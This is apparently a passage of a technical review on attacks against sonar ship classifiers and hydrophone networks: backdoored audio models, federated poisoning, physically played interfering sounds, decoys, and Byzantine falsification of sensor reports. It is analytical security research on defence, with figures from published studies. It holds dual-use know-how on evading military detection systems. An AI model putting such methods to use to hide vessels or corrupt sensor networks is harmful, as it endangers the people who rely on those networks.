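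A backdoor can also enter a classifier through a pretrained model. Many research groups start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection and adapt it to their own task. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, start with networks trained on photographs. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) finds that a backdoor placed in a general-purpose audio model survives adaptation to later tasks. The trigger sounds seriously harmed the adapted backdoored models but had little effect on clean models. A sonar group could therefore label every ship recording correctly and still deploy a backdoored classifier. None of these experiments used ship noise, and a trigger played at sea would have to remain recognisable after travelling through the water.

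### When nodes train the model together

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the updated model. The method appeals to designers of underwater networks because raw recordings are too large to send. But even the compact network that Soti and colleagues used on DeepShip has about 157,000 parameters, so at four bytes each, one update would take more than nine hours to send over a 150-bit-a-second acoustic link. In *TAFL-UWSN*, Anwar, Abrar and colleagues (2026) instead have an underwater vehicle visit the nodes to collect the updates.

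The usual way to combine updates is a weighted average,

θ = Σₙ (Dₙ / ΣₖDₖ) θₙ,

where θₙ is the model from node n and Dₙ the number of clips it trained on. In a network of five nodes with equal amounts of data, each controls a fifth of the result. The server never sees the recordings, so it cannot listen to them to find out whether a strange update comes from an attacker or from an honest node in unusual water.

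A hostile participant can mislabel its own clips, plant triggers or use the gradient methods. *REVERB-FL* (Peechara and Sahay, 2025) studies participants that perturb their training spectrograms in the direction that raises the loss but leave the labels correct, so inspecting the labels would not reveal the tampering.

Experiments outside sonar suggest how the damage grows with the number of attackers. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), 3,400 honest participants trained a model through a server that limited how much any one update could change it. Adding 179 fake participants, 5 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points from about 87.5 per cent. The loss was 3.7 points with 10 per cent fake participants, 7.5 with 20 per cent and 17.0 with 30 per cent. Real participants under an attacker's control did more harm than fake ones, lowering accuracy by 3.0 points when they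 made up 5 per cent of the total.

A hydrophone network is far smaller. In a network of five nodes, one captured node makes up 20 per cent of the participants, a share that would take 850 fakes in that experiment. The loss of 7.5 points may not carry over, because a server with only five participants cannot average out oddities as well as one with thousands.

Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019), in *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, examined poisoning in military networks that have no central server and whose members update one another directly. Anwar and colleagues simulated an underwater network that weights each update by how reliably its node has behaved, and report accuracy above 92 per cent with up to 30 per cent of nodes malicious. Their model classifies network traffic as normal or malicious, which is easier than telling cargo ships from tankers,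 so the scheme would still need testing on ship noise.

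## Simulations and playback tests: interfering sound that must travel to the sensor

The gradient attacks on ship noise edited stored spectrograms. An attacker with only physical access cannot do this, and the water alters any sound they make before it reaches the hydrophone. The evidence on such physical attacks comes mainly from one underwater simulation and a larger number of experiments with loudspeakers and microphones in air.

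### What the water does to an interfering sound

Sound weakens as it spreads, so the strength of an interfering signal at the hydrophone depends on the distance to the device emitting it. In deep open water, sound pressure roughly halves each time that distance doubles.

Echoes change a signal's mix of frequencies as well as its strength. Suppose a device emits two equally strong tones, at 400 and 800 hertz, and an echo from the seabed arrives 1.25 milliseconds after the direct sound and half as strong. The delay is half a cycle at 400 hertz, so the echo weakens the lower tone by half, and a full cycle at 800 hertz, so it strengthens the higher tone by half. The hydrophone therefore receives the higher tone three times as strong as the lower one.

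Acoustic engineers describe a path by its impulse response, which is what the hydrophone would record if the source made one sharp click: the click itself, then its echoes. With hₛ for the path from the ship and hᵢ for the path from the interfering device, the hydrophone receives

s = hₛ ∗ g + hᵢ ∗ f + n,

where g is the ship's sound, f the device's sound and n the background noise. The star stands for convolution, which means that every instant of the emitted sound arrives with its own train of echoes and that all of these add up. Someone with logical access can replace s itself. Someone with physical access controls only f, and has to know or guess the other four terms to predict the result.

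Those terms keep changing. Omeke and colleagues explain that the speed of sound varies with temperature, salinity and pressure, so the paths bend differently over the day and the year. A model of the path can go out of date within minutes. Wind speed and water depth also affect the strength and frequency content of the received sound, according to *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024).

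Timing is another difficulty, which radio researchers also face. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) distinguishes between attackers who have direct access to the classifier's input, those who transmit in step with the target's signal, and those who transmit from a separate device without synchronisation. An attacker using a separate device under water is in the third group unless the device can coordinate with the ship. Misjudging a distance by only 1.9 metres shifts a 400-hertz tone by half a cycle, which turns reinforcement into cancellation.

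### A simulated submarine and interferer

Bassett and colleagues put the problem into mathematics for a submarine that passes a listening station. They place three points in the water: a source at xₛ that emits the submarine's sound g(t), an interferer at xᵢ that emits f(t), and a detector at x_d. The wave equation connects them:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t) δ(x − xᵢ) + g(t) δ(x − xₛ).

Here u is the sound pressure at each place and time, and c is the speed of sound, 1,525 metres a second. The term ∇²u is a measure of how the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it. This difference makes the wave travel. Each δ places a sound source at a single point.

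The detector receives s(t) = u(x_d, t) and converts it into a spectrogram ŝ in decibels. A neural network Φ then decides whether the submarine is present (y = 1) or absent (y = 0). The attacker's problem is to

choose f to maximise L(Φ(ŝ), y),

where L is the same loss that the network's training reduced. Two conditions restrict the choice. The pressure must obey the wave equation, and f may contain only frequencies between 100 and 6,000 hertz, which stands in for the limits of a real loudspeaker. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, as the attacks on stored spectrograms did, but the calculation now runs back through the water as well as through the network.

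For the detector, the researchers took three networks trained on 1.2 million photographs and retrained the final layers to classify pure tones. Tones from 10 to 400 hertz counted as the submarine, and tones from 410 to 800 hertz as harmless. They trained each network on 3,200 noisy spectrograms and tested it on 800 others. For each test spectrogram that a network classified correctly, they computed a separate interfering signal.

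| Network | Accuracy without interferer | Accuracy with interferer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

The 0.125 per cent is one spectrogram out of 800. Half of the tones were harmless, so these figures cover attacks that make a harmless tone look like a submarine as well as attacks that hide a submarine.

Many of the interfering signals were faint. For one 260-hertz tone, a signal with about a tenth of the submarine's amplitude lowered Inception V3's score for "submarine" from 99.0 to 0.01 per cent. For a 70-hertz tone, a signal nearly twenty times weaker than the submarine's lowered GoogLeNet's score from 95.7 to 0.01 per cent.

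The 70-hertz example shows that the attack can work without cancelling the submarine's sound. The interferer could not emit sound below 100 hertz, so the tone reached the detector intact, but small changes elsewhere in the picture reversed the decision. A rule that checked whether the loudest frequency was above 400 hertz should have given the right answer. Such a rule could not tell real ships apart, but its likely success here suggests that these networks were vulnerable because of the features they had learned to use.

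### How close the simulation is to the sea

The simulated water was a flat square, 100 metres on each side, with no surface or seabed. Its edges absorbed most of the sound that reached them, so the detector received almost no echoes. Sound also weakens more slowly in two dimensions than in three, losing about 10 decibels instead of 20 with each tenfold increase in distance.

Nothing in the square moved during the experiments, although the paper's equations allow both the submarine and the interferer to move. By the paper's coordinates, the interferer was 7.9 metres from the submarine, on the straight line to a detector 78.5 metres from the submarine. The two sounds therefore followed nearly the same path, which favours the attack. If the submarine had moved along that line at two metres a second relative to the interferer, the alignment of the two sounds at 400 hertz would have reversed within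 about a second, the length of the simulated recording.

The attacker also knew everything in advance, including the noise. Each signal was computed for one known spectrogram with its own random background noise, whereas a device at sea has to emit its sound before the noise arrives. Bassett and colleagues leave universal signals, which would work under any background noise, to future work. Without them, the near-zero accuracies are a worst case that no real attacker could achieve.

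The noise probably made the attack easier than it would be at sea. The researchers made the noise in each frequency band proportional to the strength of the received tone in that band, so bands far from the tone contained very little noise, and a weak added sound stood out there. At sea, background noise fills those bands whether or not a submarine is present.

The model of the water was coarse, too. The simulation solved the wave equation at 11,836 points spread over 10,000 square metres, which works out to a mean spacing of about 0.9 metres. An 800-hertz wave is 1.9 metres long, so there were about two points per wavelength, compared with the ten recommended by a common rule of thumb.

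The results were worse at higher frequencies. In the 70-hertz example, the paper reports a visible difference at 1,150 hertz, where the wavelength is 1.3 metres and the mesh has fewer than two points per wavelength. A mesh needs at least two to represent a wave, so some of the interference may have reached the detector in a way that sound in real water would not. The researchers call the mesh fairly coarse and the experiments a proof of concept. They expect a more realistic model to need several hours of computing each time it solves the wave equation.

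Pure tones are also very different from ship noise. A tone is one line on a spectrogram, and the network only had to tell whether that line was above or below 400 hertz. It is unknown whether classifiers of real ship noise are easier or harder to mislead with a distant sound.

In the simulation, which assumed the simplest possible water and an attacker with perfect knowledge, the attack worked through a loudspeaker and water with perturbations small enough to escape notice. This weakens the argument for complacency that an attacker who must transmit sound this way could not keep the perturbations that small.

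### Playback attacks in air

Experiments with speech give some idea of how much less often an attack succeeds in a real room than in simulation. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe "Please open the door" in place of the words spoken. They designed the alterations to work in a wide range of simulated rooms, where the recogniser produced the exact phrase 86 per cent of the time. It never produced the exact phrase when a loudspeaker played the same recordings in a real office, half a metre from the microphone.

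The success rate rose from zero to 8.4 per cent when the researchers simulated only rooms whose echoes lasted about as long as the office's. They suspect their simulation lacked the distortions that the loudspeaker and microphone add. Making the alterations withstand echoes also made them easier to hear. Listeners judged 82 per cent of the original clips to be clean, compared with 14 per cent of the basic attacks and 2 per cent of those built to withstand echoes.

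Bassett and colleagues tested each signal in the same simulated water for which they had computed it, which made the test easier. But Ettenhofer and colleagues had to get a whole sentence exactly right, while the submarine's interferer only had to flip a yes-or-no answer. The fall from 86 per cent to zero is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss at sea, but a good reason to expect one.

Some playback attacks work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested one against a system that confirms people's identity by voice (*Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, 2021). A volunteer spoke to a microphone 1.7 metres away in a meeting room while a nearby laptop played the interfering sound, an arrangement that resembles the submarine and its separate device. In trials between two male volunteers, the system accepted each man as the other every time,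 whichever of 15 sentences he spoke. It never made that mistake when the laptop played random noise with the same peak strength. The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers had full knowledge of the model and had measured the room's impulse response.

Other results mostly fall between these extremes. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) included echoes and background noise, which had defeated earlier playback attempts, in their calculation of the attack. According to Ettenhofer and colleagues, the method worked only for phrases of two or three words. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used three playback devices and three recorders against voice-identity systems, and report that attacks designed for playback still had a success rate of at least 33.5 per cent.

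Distance and surroundings affect how well interfering sound works. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered speech to prevent voice assistants from transcribing it. Google's assistant failed on all ten clips at 10 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, it failed on five, Apple's on eight and Amazon's on three. In a separate test with one language model, the success rate for one of the three speakers was 25 per cent in a bedroom and 75 per cent outdoors.

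A fair playback test also has to measure the errors that playback causes by itself. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes this control, using 100 ordinary utterances played and re-recorded in one indoor setting. A speech recogniser got 7.45 per cent of the words wrong for these utterances and 78.23 per cent for altered versions of them. A sonar trial would need the same comparison, since ship classifiers make many errors even with no interferer in the water.

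The work closest to ship classification concerns everyday sounds such as sirens, dogs and gunshots. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) had no access to the models they attacked, so they worked only on public models from the CLAP family, which match sounds with text descriptions and form part of many other systems. They played the resulting sounds through a small loudspeaker on a noisy street and in a car, and recorded them with an iPhone. One target model that shared no trained values with the public ones still gave the attackers' chosen label 18 to 19 per cent of the time.

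That model was right on only 40 to 49 per cent of clean clips, and one of the two datasets has ten classes, so random guessing would produce the chosen label one time in ten. The stronger attack generated entirely new sounds, such as a different gunshot that the model would label as something else. Adding small perturbations to existing recordings succeeded only 1.25 to 11.8 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. This weaker result is more relevant to hiding a ship, because a ship cannot replace its own noise and the interferer's sound has to mix with it.

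Hidden triggers also work when played through a loudspeaker. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, one loudspeaker played speech while a second played the trigger, and the backdoored recogniser got at least 80 per cent of the words wrong. A trigger only has to be recognisable when it reaches the sensor, which is easier than misleading a clean model.

An attacker under water would face several problems that these experimenters did not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could measure their room because they controlled the microphone, whereas an outsider cannot listen through someone else's hydrophone. The sound would also have to travel many more wavelengths, 800 across three kilometres of sea at 400 hertz, compared with about five across 1.7 metres of air at 1,000 hertz. The sea surface changes its echoes with every wave, while the walls of a meeting room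 stay in place. However, ship noise is steadier than speech, which helps the attacker because its next few seconds are easier to predict.

### Imitation and false targets

Calculated perturbations are fragile because their exact shape matters. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that slight misalignment, background noise or a particular device's characteristics can make them fail, and that most researchers have tested them only on digital files. Replayed and synthetic voices generally survive playback better because they reproduce broad features of the voice, such as its resonances, which a room and a microphone leave largely intact.

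An attacker can imitate a sound that the classifier already recognises. A device that plays the noise of a cargo ship creates a false target, and naval decoys that imitate a submarine work the same way. The attacker does not need to know the network's weights, architecture or training data. Training the classifier to resist perturbations would not help, because the label "cargo" describes the sound correctly and the mistake is to conclude that a ship is there.

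An attacker could imitate whale calls to slow shipping where there are no whales, if the network protects whales, or to make a naval operator dismiss a signal as wildlife. Human review is only a partial safeguard. The whale buoy's analyst, for example, judged calls by the shape of their pitch tracks, which a faithful imitation reproduces.

Playback leaves traces that a detector can sometimes catch. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a detector for replayed speech. It wrongly accepted as live speech 37.7 per cent of attack recordings from earlier studies, which had to be played entirely through a loudspeaker, and 67.7 per cent of their own, in which a live person spoke over the interfering sound. A replayed ship recording would carry echoes from both the place where it was first recorded and the place where it is played. None of these experiments used ship sounds, so it is not known whether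 a detector could pick out those echoes in ocean noise.

Jamming is an even cruder attack. Jin and colleagues found that Amazon's assistant produced no output for speech altered by one rival method because the added noise was too strong, and they counted those trials as failures. For someone trying to hide a ship, a missed detection would be a success, although operators would probably notice the noise.

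### One interferer, several hydrophones

Each hydrophone in a network has its own paths to the ship and to the interferer. For hydrophone j, the received sound is

sⱼ = hₛⱼ ∗ g + hᵢⱼ ∗ f + nⱼ.

The attacker chooses a single f, but the path hᵢⱼ turns it into a different sound at every hydrophone.

In the layout used by Bassett and colleagues, the interferer's sound travels 7.9 metres less than the submarine's to reach the detector. At a second hydrophone, equally far from the submarine but 52 metres from the first, the difference would be 5.9 metres. That change is half a wavelength at 400 hertz, so an interfering component at that frequency that strengthened the submarine's sound at the first hydrophone would weaken it at the second. Changing the timing to correct this would spoil the effect at the first. Echoes would add further differences at each frequency.

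Some of the effect might still carry over, because in cells where the submarine is nearly silent, the interferer's sound dominates and its alignment hardly matters. The 70-hertz example also suggests that changes away from the main tone can be enough. But the study used only one detector, so the question remains open, and there appears to be no published test of one interferer against several separated hydrophones that feed a ship classifier.

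The closest test is a simulation of radio receivers in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). A signal fitted to the path to one receiver had no effect on a second, but a signal computed for both paths fooled both receivers with one transmission. Computing that joint signal required knowledge of both paths, both classifiers and the input at both receivers. The researchers attribute the first signal's failure at the second receiver to the different paths, but the two classifiers also had different training data, which may account for part of it. That difference would be absent in a sonar network where every node runs the same model.

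Two acoustic experiments each targeted a single device that had several microphones. In *Adversarial Music* (2019), researchers played specially computed music 2.3 metres from an Amazon Echo, which has seven microphones, and found it effective at stopping the device from responding to its wake word. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2026) simulated a drone that locates itself in a room from the sound of its own rotors. One loudspeaker raised the average position error from just under 5 per cent to 37.4 per cent, on a scale set by the room's size. A single repeating signal worked across most of the room.

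That result shows that an attack need not depend on one exact position. However, Shor and colleagues allowed the interference to reach half the average strength of the drone's own sound, much more than in the submarine examples. They also simulated only two dimensions, with simple noise. The drone's microphones sit close together, while the nodes of a sonar network may be kilometres apart.

Over such distances, the drop in loudness alone limits a faint perturbation. If a device is 100 metres from one node and three kilometres from another, its sound pressure at the second is about a thirtieth of that at the first (about 30 decibels lower), assuming open water and no absorption. If the ship were equally loud at both nodes, a signal with a tenth of the ship's amplitude at the first would have only a three-hundredth at the second. In a three-node network that decides by majority vote, the attacker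 would have to mislead two nodes.

An imitation does not need such precision, and several nodes may recognise it. But its strength and arrival times at each node match the loudspeaker's position. If the device imitates a distant cargo ship by playing softly near one hydrophone, the other nodes will receive much less sound than a real ship at that distance would produce, and cross-checks between sensors can detect the discrepancy.

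## The theory of false reports from compromised sensors

Comparing reports from different nodes exposes a false sound only if the nodes report truthfully, and Byzantine nodes may not. The research on such nodes is mostly mathematics and simulation, much of it on radio networks. Its results apply to any network whose nodes each send a short verdict to a fusion centre, if the network meets the same assumptions.

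### From nine reports to one decision

In the standard model, each node decides for itself whether a target is present and sends one bit, 1 for "target" or 0 for "no target". An honest node has detection probability d and false alarm probability f. The examples here use nine nodes with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) uses the same probabilities in several of its examples.

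Under a majority rule, the fusion centre announces a target if at least five of the nine nodes send 1. More generally, it can require K of N nodes. The network then detects a target with probability

Σ (N choose i) dⁱ (1 − d)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = K to N.

Replacing d with f gives the network's false alarm probability. For the nine nodes and a majority rule, the network's detection probability is 0.980 and its false alarm probability is 0.0009, so the network is far more reliable than any of its nodes.

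A likelihood-ratio rule sets K according to how strongly each report favours one answer and how common targets are. A 1 is eight times as likely when a target is present as when none is (0.8/0.1), and a 0 is 4.5 times as likely when none is (0.9/0.2). The fusion centre multiplies the ratios for a target, dividing by 4.5 for each 0, and compares the result with the odds against a target before any reports came in. If a target is present half the time, those odds are 1 to 1. Four 1s and five 0s give 8⁴/4.5⁵, or about 2.2, so four 1s are enough. If a target is present only 1 per cent of the time, the result must exceed 99. Five 1s give about 80 and six give about 2,900, so the fusion centre needs six. When all the nodes are equally good, the rule is always equivalent to counting 1s, with K depending on how common targets are.

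### How false reports weaken the evidence

Let a be the chance that a node is Byzantine. A Byzantine node makes the same measurement as an honest one but may change the bit before sending it. It turns a 0 into a 1 with probability p, and a 1 into a 0 with probability q. If a target is present, the fusion centre receives a 1 from any given node with probability

D = (1 − a)d + a[(1 − q)d + p(1 − d)].

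The first term covers honest nodes. Inside the brackets are the Byzantine nodes that detected the target and left the 1 alone, and those that missed it and sent a 1 anyway. Collecting the terms in d gives

D = d[1 − a(p + q)] + ap.

The same steps for an empty sea give F = f[1 − a(p + q)] + ap. Subtracting one from the other leaves

D − F = (d − f)[1 − a(p + q)].

The attack therefore multiplies the gap between the detection and false-alarm probabilities by 1 − a(p + q). When a(p + q) = 1, a sensor is as likely to report a 1 without a target as with one, so no fusion rule can extract any information about the target from the reports. Kailkhura and colleagues call such a fusion centre blind, because it can do no better than guess from how common targets are.

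Since p and q cannot exceed 1, their sum cannot exceed 2, so at least half the sensors must be Byzantine to blind the fusion centre. *The Internet of Things* (2018), a review of secure distributed inference, gives the same threshold and adds that a suitable choice of K can resist any smaller share.

When more than half the nodes are compromised, flipping every bit is no longer the attacker's best strategy. If 80 per cent of nodes flip everything, the factor is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the reports carry information again, and a fusion centre that knew this could treat each 1 as evidence against a target. Flipping less often, with p + q = 1/0.8 = 1.25, brings the factor back to zero.

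### Nine nodes, a third of them Byzantine

Suppose each of the nine nodes independently has a one-third chance of being Byzantine, and the fusion centre uses a majority rule. If Byzantine nodes flip every bit, D falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and F rises from 0.1 to 0.37, so the gap between D and F shrinks to a third. The table compares this attack with others.

| What Byzantine nodes do | Network's detection probability | Network's false alarm probability |
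|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Flip every bit | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Always send 0 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| Always send 1 | 0.997 | 0.27 |
| Know the truth and send the opposite | 0.58 | 0.27 |

False alarms damage an operator's trust the most. If a target is present 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of the network's alarms are genuine when it is not under attack, but fewer than 4 per cent are genuine when a third of nodes flip every bit.

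An attacker who wants to hide a submarine does better by making Byzantine nodes always send 0 than by making them flip every bit. Always sending 0 lowers detection to 0.58, while flipping lowers it only to 0.73 because it also turns a Byzantine node's own misses into correct reports. Always sending 0 also produces almost no false alarms that might make operators suspicious. It could blind the fusion centre completely only if every node were Byzantine, but an attacker can hide a target without blinding the centre completely.

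The figures depend on whether "a third" is the exact share of Byzantine nodes or the probability that each node is Byzantine. If exactly three of the nine nodes are Byzantine and flip every bit, the detection probability is 0.78 and the false alarm probability is only 0.09. If each node is Byzantine independently, there is a 14 per cent chance that five or more are, which gives them a majority.

Rare targets become hard to detect well before half the nodes are Byzantine. If a third of the nodes flip their reports, a 1 is only 1.64 times as likely when a target is present as when one is absent. Even if all nine nodes report 1, the likelihood ratio is 84, which does not overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against a target. The rule that makes the fewest errors would therefore ignore the nodes, although two thirds of them are probably honest. A navy would not use that rule, since it would consider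 a missed submarine far worse than a false alarm, but it could keep its detection probability up only by accepting many more false alarms.

### The attacker's best strategy

Kailkhura and colleagues work out the most damaging choice of p and q for different states of knowledge. They measure damage by the total probability of error, which weights the miss rate by how often a target is present and the false-alarm rate by how often one is absent.

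If the attacker does not know the fusion rule, the natural aim is to make each report as misleading as possible. The best strategy then depends on how common targets are. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, flipping every bit is best if a target is present between 11 and 82 per cent of the time. If targets are rarer, most errors come from false alarms, so Byzantine nodes should always send 1. If targets are more common, they should always send 0.

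An attacker may instead know that the fusion centre uses a majority rule and will not adjust it. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that the worst attack is then either to flip every bit, always send 1, or always send 0. They show that if either p or q is held fixed, the network's error is greatest when the other is at one end of its range. The proof holds only when the Byzantine share is below a bound, which is 0.30 for the nine-node network. Their ten-node illustration uses a share of 0.37, which exceeds its bound of 0.31. For nine nodes with a third Byzantine and a target present half the time, the error probability is 23 per cent if Byzantine nodes flip every bit, 21 per cent if they always send 0, and 13 per cent if they always send 1.

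A fusion centre that knows the attacker's strategy can choose K to suit it, which makes false reports in one direction easy to correct. If Byzantine nodes always send 0, lowering K from five to three restores the nine-node network's detection probability to 0.94, with a false alarm probability of 0.02. Lowering K does not work when the nodes send both false 0s and false 1s, because the false 1s would then cause more false alarms. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that flipping every bit is the best attack on a fully informed fusion centre whenever fewer than half the nodes are Byzantine.

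In practice, the fusion centre may know only that the share of compromised nodes is unlikely to exceed some limit. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, recommend designing for that limit. In a large network, the error probability falls roughly as e⁻ᶜᴺ as the number of nodes N grows. If the true share is below the limit, a rule designed for the limit still achieves at least the value of C calculated for it.

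A network designed to tolerate a large share of compromised nodes needs many more nodes. For nodes with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, C falls from 0.35 without an attack to 0.028 if a third of the nodes flip every bit. The network would then need about twelve times as many nodes to make errors as rare as before, and two-thirds of the new nodes would have to be honest.

In all of these results, the best attack is the one that causes the most errors overall. An attacker who only needs one submarine to pass unnoticed on one night may choose a different attack, as the nine-node table shows.

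### Attacker and fusion centre as a game

A fusion centre can learn more if the same nodes stay Byzantine from one decision to the next. Suppose it works out that node 4 flips every bit. It can then reverse node 4's reports and get as much information from them as from an honest node's. To prevent this, node 4 could flip each bit with probability one half, which makes its reports useless even when reversed. But random flipping pushes the fusion centre towards a wrong decision less strongly than flipping every bit does. The better choice for the attacker depends on how easily the fusion centre can tell which nodes are Byzantine.

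*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) treats this choice as a game. The simulated network has 20 nodes, each wrong 10 per cent of the time before any tampering. The fusion centre collects reports on four successive states, each equally likely to be "target" or "no target". It picks the sequence of states that best explains all the reports, taking into account every possible set of Byzantine nodes. The attacker chooses how often Byzantine nodes flip their bits, and the fusion centre chooses what flipping rate to assume. One side's gain is the other's loss, and at equilibrium neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

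| What the fusion centre knows | Attacker's choice at equilibrium | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each node is Byzantine with chance 0.3 | Always flip | 3.5% |
| Each node is Byzantine with chance 0.4 | Always flip | 19% |
| Each node is Byzantine with chance 0.45 | Always flip | 33% |
| Exactly 6 of 20 are Byzantine | Flip half the time | 0.04% |
| Exactly 8 of 20 are Byzantine | A random choice: always flip (82%) or flip half the time (18%) | 0.36% |
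| Exactly 9 of 20 are Byzantine | Always flip | 5.5% |

With eight Byzantine nodes, no fixed choice is stable, so the attacker has to be unpredictable. If the attacker always flipped the nodes' reports, the fusion centre would flip them back, and the attacker would then gain by switching.

The error probability is about 90 times higher when six nodes are Byzantine on average than when exactly six are. Kallas attributes the difference to the fusion centre's better knowledge in the second case, which lets it identify the Byzantine nodes. But most of the difference seems to come from cases in which at least half the nodes happen to be Byzantine. If each of 20 nodes has a 0.3 chance of being Byzantine, the chance of eleven or more is 1.7 per cent and the chance of exactly ten is 3.1 per cent. A fusion centre that always failed with eleven or more, failed half the time with ten and never failed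 with fewer would have an error probability of 3.3 per cent, close to the 3.5 per cent in the simulation. The same calculation gives 19 and 33 per cent for the other two chances, which also match the simulation.

A defender therefore gains more from a firm limit on how many nodes an attacker could capture than from a low average. Kallas also tested such limits, and found an error probability of 2.1 per cent when the fusion centre had only the information that fewer than half the nodes were Byzantine. Lowering the limit to fewer than a third cut the error to 0.02 per cent and changed the attacker's best choice to flipping half the time.

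Longer observation also helps, provided that honest nodes are in the majority. With exactly nine Byzantine nodes, observing ten successive states instead of four cut the error from 5.5 to 0.16 per cent. When each node had a 0.3 chance of being Byzantine, the error fell only from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent, because more reports do not help when most of them come from Byzantine nodes. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of states, which kept Kallas from simulating longer sequences.

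A simpler fusion centre discards reports from suspect nodes. In separate simulations with 100 nodes, Kallas found that the attacker's best choice against this kind of centre was throughout to flip every report. A fusion centre could recover information from consistently flipped reports by inverting them, but discarding them loses that information, so the attacker has less reason to flip at random.

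### Several ship classes

A node that names a class of ship, or reports how strong a signal is, sends one of M symbols instead of a single bit. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, study an attacker who does not know the thresholds that nodes use to turn measurements into symbols. Such an attacker can blind the fusion centre with the fewest nodes by never sending the true symbol and choosing evenly among the others. If an honest node would send symbol m with probability uₘ, the fusion centre receives it with probability

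vₘ = a/(M − 1) + uₘ[1 − aM/(M − 1)].

The bracket is zero when a = (M − 1)/M. This is the familiar one half for two symbols, three quarters for four, and 99.6 per cent for the 256 symbols of an eight-bit report.

In a simple example, honest nodes label a cargo ship "cargo" with probability 0.7 and give each of three other labels with probability 0.1. Each Byzantine node replaces its own label with one of the other three, chosen with equal probability. If a third of nodes are Byzantine, the fusion centre receives "cargo" with probability 0.5 and each other label with probability 0.17, so "cargo" still has a clear lead. If three quarters are Byzantine, it receives all four labels equally often.

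Nadendla and colleagues warn that finer reports use more energy and bandwidth, but for a node that already sends a JANUS message, seven more bits add only about 0.05 seconds. When the task was to estimate a quantity in heavy noise, coarser reports did better than finer ones as long as few nodes were Byzantine.

The higher threshold protects only against an attacker who treats the symbols as meaningless, and ship labels have obvious meanings. An attacker could have Byzantine nodes swap "cargo" and "tanker" and report every other class truthfully. If honest nodes identify each of these two classes correctly with probability 0.7 and mistake it for the other with probability 0.1, and half the nodes are Byzantine, the fusion centre receives each of the two labels with probability 0.4 whether the ship is a cargo ship or a tanker. It can still recognise tugs and passenger ships but can no longer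 tell a tanker from a cargo ship. An attacker who controls half the nodes can therefore make two classes indistinguishable, however many classes the network distinguishes.

Graded yes-or-no reports have the same weakness. In an example from Nadendla and colleagues, measurements centre on −1 without a signal and on +1 with one. If half the nodes are Byzantine and mirror their measurements, sending the strongest "yes" level when they should send the strongest "no", the reports give the fusion centre no information about whether a signal is present, however many levels there are. The attacker must know how the levels are arranged, but anyone who controls a node's software can probably read that from the node.

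### Networks without a fusion centre

Some networks do without a fusion centre. Each node starts with its own measurement and repeatedly adjusts it towards its neighbours' values, until all the nodes agree. In this process, called consensus, node i updates its value by

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)],

where the sum covers its neighbours and ε is a small step. With ε = 0.25, two nodes that start at 6 and 2 move to 5 and 3, then to 4.5 and 3.5, and approach 4. What one node loses in each exchange the other gains, so the total never changes and the values converge on the original average. Each node then compares that average with a threshold.

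A compromised consensus node can distort the result more than a compromised voting node, because it can send any number instead of changing a count by only one. Kallas simulates 20 nodes whose measurements average −2.5 when no target is present and +2.5 when one is. With no target present, the attacker replaces two of the measurements with +27. The average becomes (18 × −2.5 + 2 × 27)/20 = +0.45, which is above the threshold of zero, so all 20 nodes falsely detect a target. The attack needed to corrupt only 10 per cent of the measurements, whereas blinding a fusion centre that receives single bits requires corrupting half.

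Kallas proposes that each node leave out its own measurement if it is implausibly large. The attacker can respond by keeping the false values just inside the limit, so choosing the limit becomes another game. In a harder version of the task, with averages of −1 and +1, the error probability at equilibrium was 1.8 per cent when the attacker corrupted a tenth of the measurements and 11 per cent when it corrupted a fifth. Without an attack it would be about four in a million. The limit can stop a false sound from entering the average through an honest node, but a Byzantine node can ignore it.

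A Byzantine node can also falsify its value after the exchange has begun. Suppose four nodes all start at −1, and one of them adds 0.5 to its own value in every round. The total rises from −4 to zero after eight rounds and then keeps climbing, without the attacker ever having to send an extreme starting value. Kallas notes that this attack is easier to detect than a false measurement, because the node's neighbours can observe it breaking the update rule.

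Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, find that false data worsen the decisions nodes make before they reach consensus as well as the final one. They propose a weighted average that limits the influence of suspect nodes. Without a fusion centre, each node has to learn the weights from what its neighbours send.

### Where the assumptions fail

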